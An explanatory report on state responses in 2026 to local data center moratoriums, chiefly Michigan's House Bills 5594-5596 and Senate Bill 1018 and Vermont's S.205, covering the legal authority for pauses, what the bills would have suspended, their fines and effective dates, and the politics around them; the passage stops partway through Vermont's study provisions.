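# How Michigan, Vermont and Texas responded to local data center moratoriums in 2026

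## Why were states dealing with data center pauses in February 2026?

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal stop on approving, building or operating data centers, which are buildings that house computers for storing and processing data. During 2025 and early 2026, towns, cities and counties across the United States adopted such pauses, mostly in response to very large projects for artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2026, Michigan legislators proposed a statewide pause, Vermont legislators considered both a pause and permanent conditions, and a Texas state senator argued that counties had no power to impose such pauses. The dispute reached the states partly because local governments have only the powers that a state constitution or legislature gives them, and partly because a large data center needs approvals from state agencies as well as from the local community.

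### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is any room that houses servers and the networking, power and cooling equipment they need. A small firm's data center may be no bigger than a closet, according to the University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local officials. The disputes of 2026 concern "hyperscale" sites, which the guide describes as holding more than 5,000 servers and covering from 10,000 to millions of square feet. Their developers look for large plots near a high-capacity transmission line and fiber-optic cable, and near water if the cooling system uses it. They prefer places that offer tax breaks.

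Legislators usually define a large data center by its electricity demand, in megawatts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. It measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). The energy a site uses over a year is its power multiplied by the hours it runs. For a 20 MW data center at full power all year:

20 MW × 8,760 hours = 175,200 megawatt-hours, or about 175 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

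Data centers rarely draw their maximum power. Edgerly Walsh (2026), in *H.727*, his testimony to Vermont lawmakers for the Vermont Public Interest Research Group, estimated that a 20 MW site uses 140 GWh a year, which implies an average draw of about 80 percent of the maximum. At that rate, a 100 MW site would use 700 GWh a year, roughly 13 percent of the 5,400 GWh or so that all of Vermont's electricity customers now buy. Gaffney (2026), in *Vermont plugs into the data center conversation*, reported that at least three data centers already operate in Vermont's Chittenden County and together use only about 5 MW.

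Michigan's best-known project, the data center that Oracle and OpenAI plan in Saline Township, would need about 1,400 MW. The state's power plants had a total capacity of just over 32,000 MW in 2024. News coverage often expresses a data center's demand as a number of homes, which is much less exact. For the Saline project, the Michigan Townships Association (2026) gives a range of 280,000 to 900,000 homes, while public broadcaster WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) gives 1.1 million.

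### Who approves a project

The approvals differ from state to state. In Michigan, for example, a developer normally starts with zoning, the local law that divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. The Michigan Townships Association distinguishes a permitted use, which an owner is entitled to build after meeting set standards, from a special land use, which also needs the local government's approval. If the district does not allow data centers at all, the developer must request rezoning.

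The Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, oversees electricity. It approves the contracts under which utilities supply data centers, according to the *FAQ* from Michigan's Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy (EGLE). The commission can attach conditions to special contracts, according to the University of Michigan, but it has no say over where a data center goes and does not approve its construction.

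Michigan's environment department (EGLE) handles permits for particular effects of a project, such as filling wetlands, discharging wastewater or withdrawing large amounts of water. It does not choose locations, according to its *Data centers and environmental review*. In January 2026, EGLE granted the Saline project air and wetland permits that let the developer destroy about 9 acres of wetlands and install 15 diesel backup generators (Planet Detroit, 2026).

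No single Michigan body decides whether a large data center goes ahead. A township's pause stops its own zoning process, but the state's utility and environmental reviews can continue. A statewide law could stop those reviews as well.

Texas cities can zone, but counties typically cannot zone or block development on unincorporated land (land outside any city). The Texas Tribune (2026) found that nearly half of the state's planned data centers would be on such land, compared with 12 percent of existing ones.

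### What a moratorium does in law

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of the law in all fifty states, defines a development moratorium as a temporary prohibition that preserves the status quo while a government studies a problem or writes new rules. It must be part of an active planning process and address concerns the government has identified. While the moratorium lasts, officials do not approve the projects it covers. When it ends, applications go ahead under the rules then in force. The most common lengths are 180 days and one year.

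Local governments adopt pauses through either interim zoning ordinances or police-power ordinances. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes a use, such as data centers, from the list of things owners may build in a district. Because it changes zoning, it must go through the full zoning procedure, with planning commission review, public notice and a hearing. A police-power ordinance relies on a government's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. It is quicker to adopt but riskier, because a court may strike it down if it finds that the ordinance regulates land use and skipped the zoning procedure.

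Several other measures resemble a moratorium:

- A permanent ban has no end date and needs a full zoning amendment. Michigan's Zoning Enabling Act does not let local governments ban data centers as a land use, though they may regulate them, according to WKAR's *Michigan towns grappling with data centers get new planning guide* (2026).
- An ordinary zoning rule changes the terms of approval without stopping applications. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, ended the right to build data centers automatically and now requires a special exception for each.
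- Siting criteria are conditions, such as a noise limit or a minimum distance from homes, that a project must meet before it may be built at a given place. A project that meets them can proceed.

A pause often leads to new zoning rules or a ban. The city of Mason, Michigan, adopted a moratorium on January 6, 2026, and lifted it on February 3, after creating a new zoning district. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500 square feet. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* offers Groton as an example to other towns.

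Landowners sometimes argue that a pause takes their property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. The US Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a temporary stop on development is not automatically a taking. The case concerned two successive moratoriums near Lake Tahoe that lasted about 32 months in total. Courts must weigh the economic harm, the owner's investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. The majority also advised special skepticism toward pauses of more than a year. Bommarito considers a pause of 6 to 18 months strongly defensible if the government uses the time to plan, and much weaker if it does nothing.

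### Delegated authority

A local government can adopt a pause only if it has the power to do so. American states have inherent authority to regulate land, but towns and counties have only the authority their state delegates to them. Roughly 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, which limits a local government to powers the state has expressly granted, powers that necessarily follow from those grants, and powers essential to the local government's purposes. Courts applying the rule resolve any reasonable doubt against the locality. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it.

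Because local governments get their power to pause development from the state, the state can widen that power or take it away. Vermont law lets municipalities adopt interim bylaws for up to two years. South Dakota went further in 2026 with a law that bars the state from limiting local authority to regulate or ban data centers, according to a March report by MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks legislation. West Virginia did the opposite in 2025, barring counties and municipalities from restricting data centers that the state has certified. Virginia did not need a new statute to limit local power. Its supreme court held in 1975 that Fairfax County had no express or implied power to freeze development applications, and Loudoun County concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium. A legislature can also enact its own pause.

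Cities often have more power than counties because many states grant home rule to cities and keep counties or townships under Dillon's Rule. In Michigan, for example, cities and villages have home rule under the state constitution, whereas townships depend on statutes, chiefly the Zoning Enabling Act. That act provides for interim zoning ordinances but never uses the word "moratorium," and Bommarito found no Michigan appellate decision upholding a pause longer than six months. The legal basis for many of Michigan's pauses was therefore uncertain, since 17 of the 25 active pauses that WKAR had confirmed by name in late February were in townships, and five of those 17 were set to last a year or more.

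Texas counties have even less power. Robert Paterson, who studies land use at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the state views counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers." In Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, lawyers advised the commissioners that the Legislature had not authorized them to impose a moratorium, according to KERA's *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium* (2026).

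### The local pauses as of February 2026

State policy had helped attract the projects. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan attributes the state's hyperscale proposals to its tax policy, while local officials do most of the work of evaluating and negotiating them. In 2024 Michigan extended its tax exemptions through 2050 for data center developers that invest at least $250 million and employ at least 30 people. By December 2025 developers were considering at least 16 sites across ten counties. Many local zoning codes did not mention data centers, and about 40 percent of the 348 moratorium texts in Bommarito's sample from around the country cite such a gap as a reason for the pause.

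The Texas Tribune reported in February 2026 that communities in at least 14 states had enacted temporary data center pauses. That figure counts states, not communities, and excludes failed votes and pending proposals.

In early February, the news site Bridge Michigan counted at least 19 Michigan communities with pauses. WKAR reported at least 27 active pauses in its February 27 tracker but listed only 25 as confirmed. Local governments had adopted nine of those 25 in January and eight in February. WKAR left out Mason, which had already lifted its pause, and listed places with proposed or unconfirmed measures separately.

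Later national counts are much higher, but they measure different things:

- Bommarito's inventory for April 2026 has 222 entries in 30 states. It includes proposed measures and some that concern only solar, wind, battery storage or cryptocurrency mining; about 207 entries mention data centers.
- The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had attempted a pause or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), published in August. Only three had enacted permanent bans.
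- Also in August, the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a tally by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers, a category that includes rules short of a pause.
- By October nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

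The two August figures differ by a factor of seven, so comparing one tracker's number with another's does not reliably measure growth. Dates within a single inventory are safer evidence. Bommarito's inventory lists 59 measures from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026.

Legislators in more than 30 states filed over 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, compared with somewhat more than 200 in all of 2025, MultiState reported on February 20. Most of the 2026 bills did not propose a pause. By early March, legislators in at least 11 states, including Michigan and Vermont, had introduced statewide moratorium bills, but no state had enacted one, according to States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026).

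### Timeline of February 2026

- February 5: A Vermont House committee opened hearings on H.727, a bill of siting criteria for large data centers. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026) lists further hearings on February 11, 12, 13, 18, 24, 25 and 26. The state Senate had a separate bill, S.205, that would impose a pause.
- February 10: In Texas, the Hood County commissioners court, the county's elected governing body, rejected a six-month pause by three votes to two, as Texas Scorecard reported. Shortly before the vote the county attorney disclosed a letter in which state senator Paul Bettencourt denied that counties had the power to adopt one.
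- February 24: The Hood County commissioners rejected a pause again, by the same margin, and agreed to ask the Texas attorney general whether the county had the authority to impose one.
- February 26: Republican and Democratic members of the Michigan House introduced three bills to pause approvals of new data centers until April 1, 2027.

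## What would Michigan's bills have stopped?

Michigan's House Bills 5594, 5595 and 5596 would have stopped state and local governments from approving data centers of any size until April 1, 2027, and would have barred anyone from starting to operate one before then. Data centers already running could have stayed open, and developers could have kept the permits they held. Six Republicans and four Democrats introduced the bills on February 26, 2026. None had become law by early December.

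The three bills would have changed different parts of Michigan law:

- House Bill 5594, from Republican Jennifer Wortz, would have created a "data center regulation act" suspending local approvals, state environmental permits and the opening of new sites.
- House Bill 5595, from Democrat Dylan Wegela, would have stopped the Michigan Public Service Commission from approving power contracts and rates for data centers.
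- House Bill 5596, from Republican Joseph Fox, would have made local zoning ordinances subject to the new act.

### The definition of a data center

In June 2026 state senator Jim Runestad introduced a matching package in the Senate. His main bill, the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1018* (2026), is the counterpart of House Bill 5594. BillTrack50's *MI HB5594* (2026) summarizes the House bill as having the same prohibitions, fine and end date.

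Senate Bill 1018 defines a data center as a facility of one or more buildings that "is designed and intended for housing, and does house," equipment to centralize the storage and processing of data. The definition has no minimum size in megawatts, square feet or servers, so it covers a small stand-alone data center on the same terms as a 1,000 MW campus. It probably excludes a server closet in an office building, since the building wasn't designed to house servers.

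Wortz told Planet Detroit that lawmakers had considered exempting smaller data centers but thought it could be difficult to distinguish them from larger ones. She wanted to use the pause to develop rules for different scales. Lawmakers could distinguish facilities by electricity demand, as other states' bills do. A Michigan House bill from April, summarized by BillTrack50 (2026), would have had the Public Service Commission set thresholds for a "large-scale data center" by considering effects on the grid and on other customers' utility bills.

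Read literally, the words "and does house" exclude a building with no equipment in it yet, which describes nearly every project seeking its first permit. Developers could have argued for that reading in court, but a judge would probably have rejected it because it defeated the purpose of the bill.

The definition also covers existing data centers. The caption of House Bill 5594 refers to "new data centers," but the clauses of the Senate text that suspend permits do not contain the word "new." So an operating data center that needed a permit for an extension or another backup generator might also have had to wait.

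### The approvals it would have suspended

Under section 5 of Senate Bill 1018, no county, township, city or village could "issue, grant, or approve" a site plan, permit, variance, easement, certificate or other authorization for a data center. Local officials could still have accepted applications, held hearings, refused projects and written new zoning rules. It is less clear whether they could have rezoned land for a data center. The bill does not list rezoning, which changes the ordinance itself, but "other authorization" might cover it.

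Section 7 would have applied the same bar to licenses and permits from EGLE, including the air and wetland permits that a large project may need.

Section 9 would have barred any person from beginning to operate a data center. The bill defines "person" to include companies and government bodies.

All three prohibitions would have begun when the act took effect and ended on April 1, 2027, and no community could have opted out. Wortz said that communities needed time to assess the challenges and that some might decide data centers were right for them, according to States Newsroom's *Wortz spearheads bipartisan effort to halt data center construction in Michigan* (2026). Under her bill, a township that had finished its assessment and wanted a project would still have had to wait. Brian Connolly, a land use attorney at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit that such communities could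 lose fast-moving projects.

The sponsors wanted lawmakers to use the pause to write protections, but Senate Bill 1018 does not require a study, a report or new rules. If the Legislature had done nothing, approvals would have resumed in April 2027 under the old law. Without a planning requirement, the pause would also have been harder to defend in court.

### Power contracts

House Bill 5595 dealt with the terms on which electric utilities supply "qualified data centers." Until April 1, 2027, the Public Service Commission could not have approved a rate, discount, contract or tariff for them, according to Legiplex's *Michigan House Bill HB5595* (2026). A tariff is a published set of prices and terms for a class of customers. The bill would have added a section to the 1939 law that created the commission.

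It is unclear which data centers the bill would have covered. Its caption in MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5595* (2026) refers to "new enterprise data centers," which sounds narrower than the definition in House Bill 5594. But Watershed Voice's *Michigan senator introduces statewide data center moratorium package* (2026) described the Senate counterpart as using the same broad definition as the main bill. With either definition, a data center that could buy power under an already approved tariff would apparently have needed no new approval from the commission. The bill would have mattered most for the largest projects, whose utilities ask the commission to approve special contracts.

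### The tie-bar and the zoning amendment

House Bills 5594 and 5596 had tie-bars to each other, according to their captions. These clauses meant that neither bill could take effect unless both were enacted.

The caption of House Bill 5595 lists no tie-bar, so the Legislature could have enacted it alone. That would have frozen new power contracts while townships went on approving site plans. The Legislature could also have enacted the other two bills without House Bill 5595, and the commission could then have approved a power contract for a data center that could not yet open.

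House Bill 5596 would have made a very short change to the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act. Section 205 of that act lists state laws that override local zoning ordinances, including laws on electric transmission lines and small wireless facilities. The text of the bill's counterpart, the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1019* (2026), shows that the amendment would have added the data center regulation act to the list.

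The amendment addressed the conflict between a pause and local zoning that already entitles an owner to build. Planet Detroit reported that the lawyer for a developer proposing a 1 GW data center in Van Buren Township said the planning commission was legally obligated to approve it. If House Bill 5596 had been in force, a township could have answered that its ordinance was subject to the state's pause.

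The pause probably did not need this amendment. Section 205 already provides that the zoning law does not limit state regulatory authority under other statutes, and a direct state prohibition would probably have overridden a local ordinance anyway. The amendment would mainly have removed an argument from future lawsuits.

It also would not have removed every legal argument against a pause. The Zoning Enabling Act's rule against total bans, known as "exclusionary zoning," applies where there is suitable land and a demonstrated need for the use, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026). Developers also base exclusionary zoning claims on the Michigan Constitution, which a statute cannot override. A pause with an end date is easier to defend against such a claim than a ban.

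### Projects already approved or under construction

Senate Bill 1018 would have barred governments from issuing new approvals and owners from starting operations, with no exemption for projects that already had approvals. It would not have revoked existing permits or prohibited construction, so a developer that already had every permit could have kept building. A developer that still needed a permit, or a certificate to occupy the finished building, would have had to stop at that point. A member of Runestad's staff described the bill somewhat more broadly, telling Watershed Voice that any project not yet operating would be "put on pause until the moratorium is up."

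Michigan lawmakers have protected approved projects before. Section 205 of the zoning law, which House Bill 5596 would have amended, protects certain renewable energy projects from losing their special land use approval. The protection applies once substantial construction has occurred, or once the developer has spent 10 percent of the construction cost or $10,000, whichever is less. The data center bills contained no similar protection.

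A pause could have missed a project as large as the one in Saline Township. The township board refused to rezone 575 acres for it in September 2025. The landowners and the developer, Related Digital, sued within days, alleging exclusionary zoning, and the township settled, which let the project proceed. On December 18, the Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, conditionally approved special contracts for DTE Electric to supply the site (*MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions*, 2025). Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel (2025) objected that the commission had approved the contracts without a contested case hearing, in which other parties could have submitted testimony.

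EGLE granted the project's permits in January, so the developer had its main state approvals before Wortz introduced her bill. House Bill 5595 would not have reopened the power contracts. The pause could still have blocked any permits the project still needed. The bar on operation would have mattered only if part of the site had been ready to open before April 2027.

### The fine compared with the cost of the Saline project

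An owner who began operating a data center during the pause would have faced a civil fine of up to $1,000 for each day of violation. The county prosecutor or the attorney general could have sued to collect it, and the money would have gone to the state's general fund. At the maximum rate, a full year of violations would have cost:

$1,000 × 365 days = $365,000

Planet Detroit reported in March 2026 that the Saline project would cost $7 billion. A year of fines would have equaled about 0.005 percent of that, or one dollar for every $19,000 of investment. Watershed Voice later reported a cost of $16 billion for a project by the same companies, but it placed the site in Genesee County, and Saline Township is in Washtenaw County. At $16 billion, a year of fines would have equaled about 0.002 percent of the cost.

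The fine alone would not have deterred a company with a finished data center of that size. An injunction, a court order to stop, was a more serious threat. The bill would have let the prosecutor or attorney general ask for one in the same lawsuit, and an owner who defied it would have risked contempt of court.

The fine applied only to starting operations. Senate Bill 1018 sets no penalty for a township that approves a site plan during the pause or for an official who issues a permit, though an opponent of the project could presumably have challenged the approval in court.

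### How long the pause would have lasted

The bills fixed only the moratorium's end date, so its length depended on when they took effect, though news reports often described it as a one-year moratorium. Under Article IV, section 27 of the Michigan Constitution, an act takes effect 90 days after the end of the session in which the Legislature passed it. The Legislature can instead give an act "immediate effect" by a vote of two-thirds of the members elected and serving in each chamber. With every seat filled, that is 74 of 110 representatives and 26 of 38 senators.

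The usual wait can be long, because a session normally runs until late in the year. Michigan's 2024 extension of its tax exemption for data centers took effect only on April 2, 2025, as the text of the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill 645* (2025) shows. A pause passed in 2026 without immediate effect would have run into the same problem:

| Assumed route | Takes effect | Length of pause |
|---|---|---|
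| Immediate effect, signed and filed July 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | 274 days |
| Immediate effect, signed and filed December 15, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 107 days |
| No immediate effect, session ends December 23, 2026 | March 24, 2027 | 8 days |
| No immediate effect, session ends December 31, 2026 | April 1 or 2, 2027 | None |

Even if the House bills had become law on the day Wortz introduced them, the pause would have lasted 399 days. The Senate version was introduced on June 4 with the same end date, so its pause could have lasted at most 301 days.

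The pause would have had little effect unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to start it at once. Overriding a veto by Governor Gretchen Whitmer would have taken the same majority. The House package had ten sponsors.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Six Republicans (Wortz, Fox, Brad Paquette, James DeSana, Rachelle Smit and Josh Schriver) and four Democrats (Wegela, Reggie Miller, Morgan Foreman and Erin Byrnes) sponsored House Bill 5594, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5594* (2026). The same ten sponsored House Bill 5595, and all but Miller sponsored House Bill 5596.

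Wortz, a farm owner who calls herself a conservationist, emphasized land. She said the land data centers clear and the electricity and water they use could outweigh their benefits to communities. She told Planet Detroit that she was not opposed to data centers but wanted time to work out where they should go and to make them pay for their own electric and water connections. She also worried that their demand for power would bring more wind, solar and battery projects to rural areas. Wortz had promised the bills earlier in the year alongside Tom Leonard, a former Republican House speaker then running for governor.

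Wortz, Wegela and Fox, whose bill contained the zoning amendment, said the package would give communities time to judge a project's consequences.

Wegela shared the concern about electricity bills and the environment, but he also objected to the data centers' purpose, saying that AI could lead to job losses and surveillance of workers. After a June rally for the bills, he told reporters that a moratorium would give people a chance to think about "what does this AI future look like" (Michigan Public, 2026). In December 2025 he had introduced a separate bill to repeal the state's tax breaks for large data centers.

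Both wings of the coalition wanted approvals to stop, so these differences did not matter much for a pause, but they would have mattered once lawmakers began writing permanent rules. For example, a requirement that data centers buy new renewable power might satisfy environmental groups but lead to the rural wind and solar projects that Wortz wanted to avoid.

### The governor, the speaker and the committees

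Whitmer, a Democrat, had promoted the Saline project as an economic boon. In February, before the House bills were introduced, her spokesperson, Stacey LaRouche, said the governor would veto any legislation that prevented the state from growing its economy and creating jobs, calling it "an automatic non-starter." By June, Whitmer had said at a news conference that she would not support a statewide moratorium, according to Watershed Voice.

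The bills also needed the support of House Speaker Matt Hall, a Republican, who decides whether a bill comes up for a vote. Hall did not answer Planet Detroit's request for comment, and Wegela acknowledged that the legislation was unlikely to succeed under Hall and Whitmer. Wegela suggested that politicians hesitated because technology companies, utilities and building trades unions, all important donors, often support the projects.

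The House sent the package to its Government Operations Committee. Runestad's three bills went to the Senate Government Operations Committee, "where legislation is often sent to die," according to States Newsroom's *Runestad proposes one-year moratorium on data centers, urging caution and scrutiny* (2026). As of June 20, LegiScan's *MI HB5594* (2026) showed no amendments to Wortz's bill and no action since a routine clerical step in the House on March 3. Neither package is known to have received a hearing or vote.

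Runestad's involvement still had some political significance because he chairs the Michigan Republican Party. He introduced Senate Bills 1018, 1019 and 1020 with fellow Republican Ruth Johnson, days after Whitmer attended the groundbreaking in Saline Township. He cited the loss of farmland and a poll commissioned by the Detroit Regional Chamber, a business group. The poll found broad support for making data centers bear the full cost of their electrical service, for clean energy requirements, and for bans on tax incentives and nondisclosure agreements. These findings support new regulations more directly than they support a pause.

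### The Senate package and Whitmer's plan

Senate Democrats proposed regulating data centers without a moratorium. In December 2025, Rosemary Bayer, Sue Shink and Erika Geiss introduced Senate Bills 761, 762 and 763, which would bar a data center from consuming more than 2 million gallons of water a day without returning it to the water system and require disclosure of water and energy use. On June 18, 2026, two weeks after Runestad introduced his bills, Democrats announced a larger package. In *Michigan Senate Democrats push for stricter data center energy, worker rules*, Hermani (2026) counted eight bills, most of them introduced that day. The environmental group NRDC counted four in *Michigan Senate Leaders Propose New Rules to Protect Residents*.

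The main energy bill, Senate Bill 1047, set terms for utilities that supply data centers. MultiState (2026) listed a contract of at least 20 years, a $100,000 application fee, requirements to buy clean energy, and minimum billing of 90 percent of contract demand (the amount of power a customer reserves). With that minimum, a data center that reserved 1,400 MW would pay for at least 1,260 MW even if it used much less. The long contract and the minimum bill are meant to protect other customers, who could otherwise have to pay for power plants and lines built for a data center that closes early or never reaches full size.

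The package would not have paused permits (Michigan Public, *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate*, 2026). Its sponsors argued that well-regulated data centers could benefit the state. Senator Mallory McMorrow said companies paying for their own power connections could help bring the grid generation that Michigan would not otherwise have.

Hermani pointed out that the package did nothing about noise. The pause would not have helped neighbors of an operating data center either. Around the start of June, residents within a mile of a data center in Dowagiac filed a proposed class action in federal court, alleging that its noise kept them from enjoying their property.

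The April House bill took a third approach by regulating local moratoriums. It would have let a community hold another public vote to extend a pause by up to 90 days in compelling circumstances, such as unfinished zoning changes. It also called for a state website with planning resources. Townships unsure how long they could lawfully pause projects might have found explicit rules more useful than a statewide stop that would have expired in April 2027.

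Whitmer supported the Senate Democrats' package. On July 15 she announced her own proposal, intended to make data centers pay the full cost of their construction and operation without raising costs for residents, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Gov. Whitmer proposes new data center safeguards for Michigan* (2026). It combined new laws with a pledge for companies to sign, and it resembled Democratic legislators' plans, according to Jackson's *Whitmer data center proposal echoes legislative Dem plans* (2026). Whitmer accepted stricter terms for data centers but still opposed a pause. Both the Democratic Senate and the Republican House would have had to pass any such law.

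### The November election and the end of the session

Data centers became an election issue over the summer. Data center opponents won August primaries for Congress, the state legislature and attorney general, according to *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* (Perkins, 2026). In November, Democrat Jocelyn Benson won the governorship by nearly 11 percentage points (*Jocelyn Benson beats John James in Michigan governor's race*, The Mining Journal, 2026). Democrats also regained the state House and added seats in the state Senate, so they will control both chambers and the governor's office in January 2027 (*Michigan Democrats will have a trifecta in Lansing*, White, 2026).

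Two days after the vote, Edwards and Vrabel (2026) reported in *Future of data centers in question as Midterm Election results slam AI* that state lawmakers were looking at tougher data center regulations. The election result was less clearly good news for supporters of a pause. It removed two obstacles, since Whitmer could not run again and Hall's party lost its majority. But Democratic leaders in the Senate had focused on regulation, and six of the ten sponsors of the House pause were Republicans, who will now be in the minority.

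The old Legislature stayed in office for a lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the arrival of new members. Hermani (2026) reported in *Gretchen Whitmer urges more action on housing. But will lame-duck be lame?* that on December 2 Whitmer was urging action on housing and some lawmakers expected a quiet session.

Any of the pause bills and Senate regulatory bills that have not passed will expire when the Legislature adjourns for 2026, because Article IV, section 13 of the Michigan Constitution lets unfinished bills carry over only from an odd-numbered year to the following even-numbered year. Supporters can introduce new versions when the next Legislature meets on January 13, 2027, but a pause would need an end date later than April 1, which will be only 78 days away. It would still need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take effect immediately. If it passed by a simple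 majority, it would probably not begin until early 2028.

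## How would Vermont's four-year bar have worked?

Vermont's S.205 would have barred anyone from building or operating a very large AI data center before July 1, 2030. In the meantime, the Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates the state's electricity and other utilities, would have studied the effects of such centers and recommended permanent rules. Senator Becca White introduced the bill with four colleagues in January 2026. The Senate Finance Committee discussed it at four sessions that winter but did not vote on it.

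### What the bill would have prohibited

The Vermont General Assembly's S.205, *An act relating to a temporary moratorium on AI data centers* (2026), covers preparing a site, starting construction and operating a data center. It has no exemption for projects that already have permits.

Vermont's S.205 would have stopped building work but does not expressly suspend approvals, whereas Michigan's bills would have suspended approvals while letting developers with permits keep building. A developer in Vermont could arguably have spent the pause obtaining permits and negotiating a power contract, then started clearing land on July 1, 2030. Agencies might have refused to process permit applications during the pause because the bill provides that no one "shall be permitted" to build, but it does not require them to refuse.

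The bill also sets no fine and names no one to enforce the bar. The need for a grid connection would probably have been the main safeguard, because a data center of this size could hardly open without one.

The bill defines an AI data center as a facility that needs "greater than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to" AI. That includes training models, running them (known as inference), simulation and producing synthetic data. The definition leaves out a good deal:

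- A data center that needs exactly 100 MW falls outside it.
- So, arguably, does a 150 MW site that uses 90 MW for AI and 60 MW for ordinary cloud storage.
- A cryptocurrency mine falls outside it at any size.

The bill does not define "facility" or specify when to count neighboring buildings together, so a developer might have tried to present a 180 MW project as two 90 MW projects.

Maria Royle, the legislative lawyer who drafted the bill, told senators that she had taken the definition from a federal executive order of July 2025. Her remarks appear in a machine-made transcript from Golden Dome VT (2026), a website that covers Vermont legislative meetings. President Trump issued the order to speed up federal permits for data centers, so the 100 MW figure was not designed for Vermont's grid. Royle said other states were using both higher and lower thresholds and that the committee could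 pick its own.

### Why "four years" is approximate

New England Public Media's *Concern over big data centers is growing* (2026) called the bill a four-year moratorium. White told the committee it was a "five year pause," and one committee member later spoke of three years.

As in Michigan, the bill set only an end date for the bar. It would have taken effect on passage, and Vermont does not require a two-thirds vote for that. The bar would have lasted almost four and a half years if the bill had become law on January 6, 2026, the day the Senate sent it to committee, and exactly four years if it had become law on July 1, 2026. "Four years" therefore fairly describes a bill passed toward the end of the 2026 session.

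### Which projects the bar could have touched

Peak demand is the most electricity that all customers draw at one time. Vermont's winter peak averaged 950 MW over five years and its summer peak 935 MW, according to VELCO's *2024 Vermont Long-Range Transmission Plan* (2024). VELCO, the Vermont Electric Power Company, runs the state's high-voltage lines. Compared with the winter figure, the bill's threshold is large:

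100 MW ÷ 950 MW = 10.5 percent

One data center just over the threshold could have raised the state's peak by more than a tenth. VELCO forecast that the winter peak would rise to 1,184 MW by 2033 if electric cars and heat pumps kept spreading at their current rate. A 100 MW data center would equal about 43 percent of that increase.

Vermont's grid might still have been able to supply a large data center. The state's demand reached 1,118 MW in the summer of 2006, well above recent peaks. Green Mountain Power, the state's largest utility, tested how much new demand the grid could take at five sites. Cam Twarog, an engineer at the utility, described the method to a House committee in February, according to Golden Dome VT. He added demand to a model in steps of 10 MW, simulating the loss of each transmission line in turn, until problems appeared. The sites could take between 50 and 200 MW, with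 the most room in southern Vermont, where the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant used to connect. Twarog called the work preliminary. S.205 would have barred AI projects in the upper part of that range and allowed those between 50 and 100 MW.

No existing Vermont data center comes close to the threshold. Royle told senators she had found one that used about 1 MW. The Finance Committee's chair described the chipmaker GlobalFoundries as by far the state's largest electricity user. It uses roughly 50 MW, according to Citizen Portal's AI-generated hearing summary, *Vermont transmission officials warn federal proposal to allow transmission-level data‑center hookups* (2026). The bill would have applied only to data centers with more than twice that load.

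The bar would not have applied to the first known attempt to bring a large data center to Vermont. Gaffney reported that in 2025 the town of St. Albans worked with a developer on two possible versions, one of 8 to 12 MW and one of 50 MW. The plans failed because connecting to the grid would have cost around $30 million. The bar also would not have covered many ordinary projects elsewhere. Edgerly Walsh cited a Boston Consulting Group projection that the average American data center would need 60 MW by 2028, although about a third of campuses would exceed 200 MW.

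VELCO had no requests to connect a large data center as of February, according to the company's testimony in *H.727, An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (Sciarrotta and Louiselle, 2026), so the bar would not have stopped any known project.

Experts disagreed about whether large data centers were likely to come to Vermont. Sam Chevalier, who studies power systems at the University of Vermont, told New England Public Media that limited infrastructure and expensive electricity made them "kind of a non-starter." Mark Sciarrotta, VELCO's general counsel, told lawmakers that data centers earn so much that they care little about electricity rates. The St. Albans case fits both views, since the developer left over the cost of a substation rather than the price of power.

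### The study

S.205 would have required the PUC to open an investigation, with input from the Department of Public Service (the state's energy planning agency) and other interested parties. Its report was due on January 15, 2027. If the bill had become law on July 1, 2026, the commission would have had six and a half months to cover:

- the added demand for electricity, the reliability and security of the grid, and ways to promote efficiency and renewable energy
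- water for cooling, and effects on water quality, air quality, ecosystems and noise
- the loss of land that could serve farming, conservation, recreation or housing
- environmental justice, which concerns whether disadvantaged communities bear more than their share of the harm, particularly in the choice of location
- a way of dividing costs that would protect other electricity customers from paying for a data center's demand, including local, state and regional grid upgrades
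- good and bad effects on jobs, local businesses and economic growth
- state and local permit requirements that would minimize harm

The commission could also have added subjects of its own.

Royle told the Finance Committee in January that a utility normally recovers its investments, plus a return, from its customers in general. Some states had proposed putting data centers in a separate class of customers that would pay for the upgrades they required. Senator Randy Brock asked what would happen if a data center went bankrupt. The danger is "stranded costs," the money a utility has spent on equipment for a customer who then leaves. Royle agreed that the bill should probably address this explicitly, and said many states required contracts of at least 10 to 15 years, with collateral and early termination fees.

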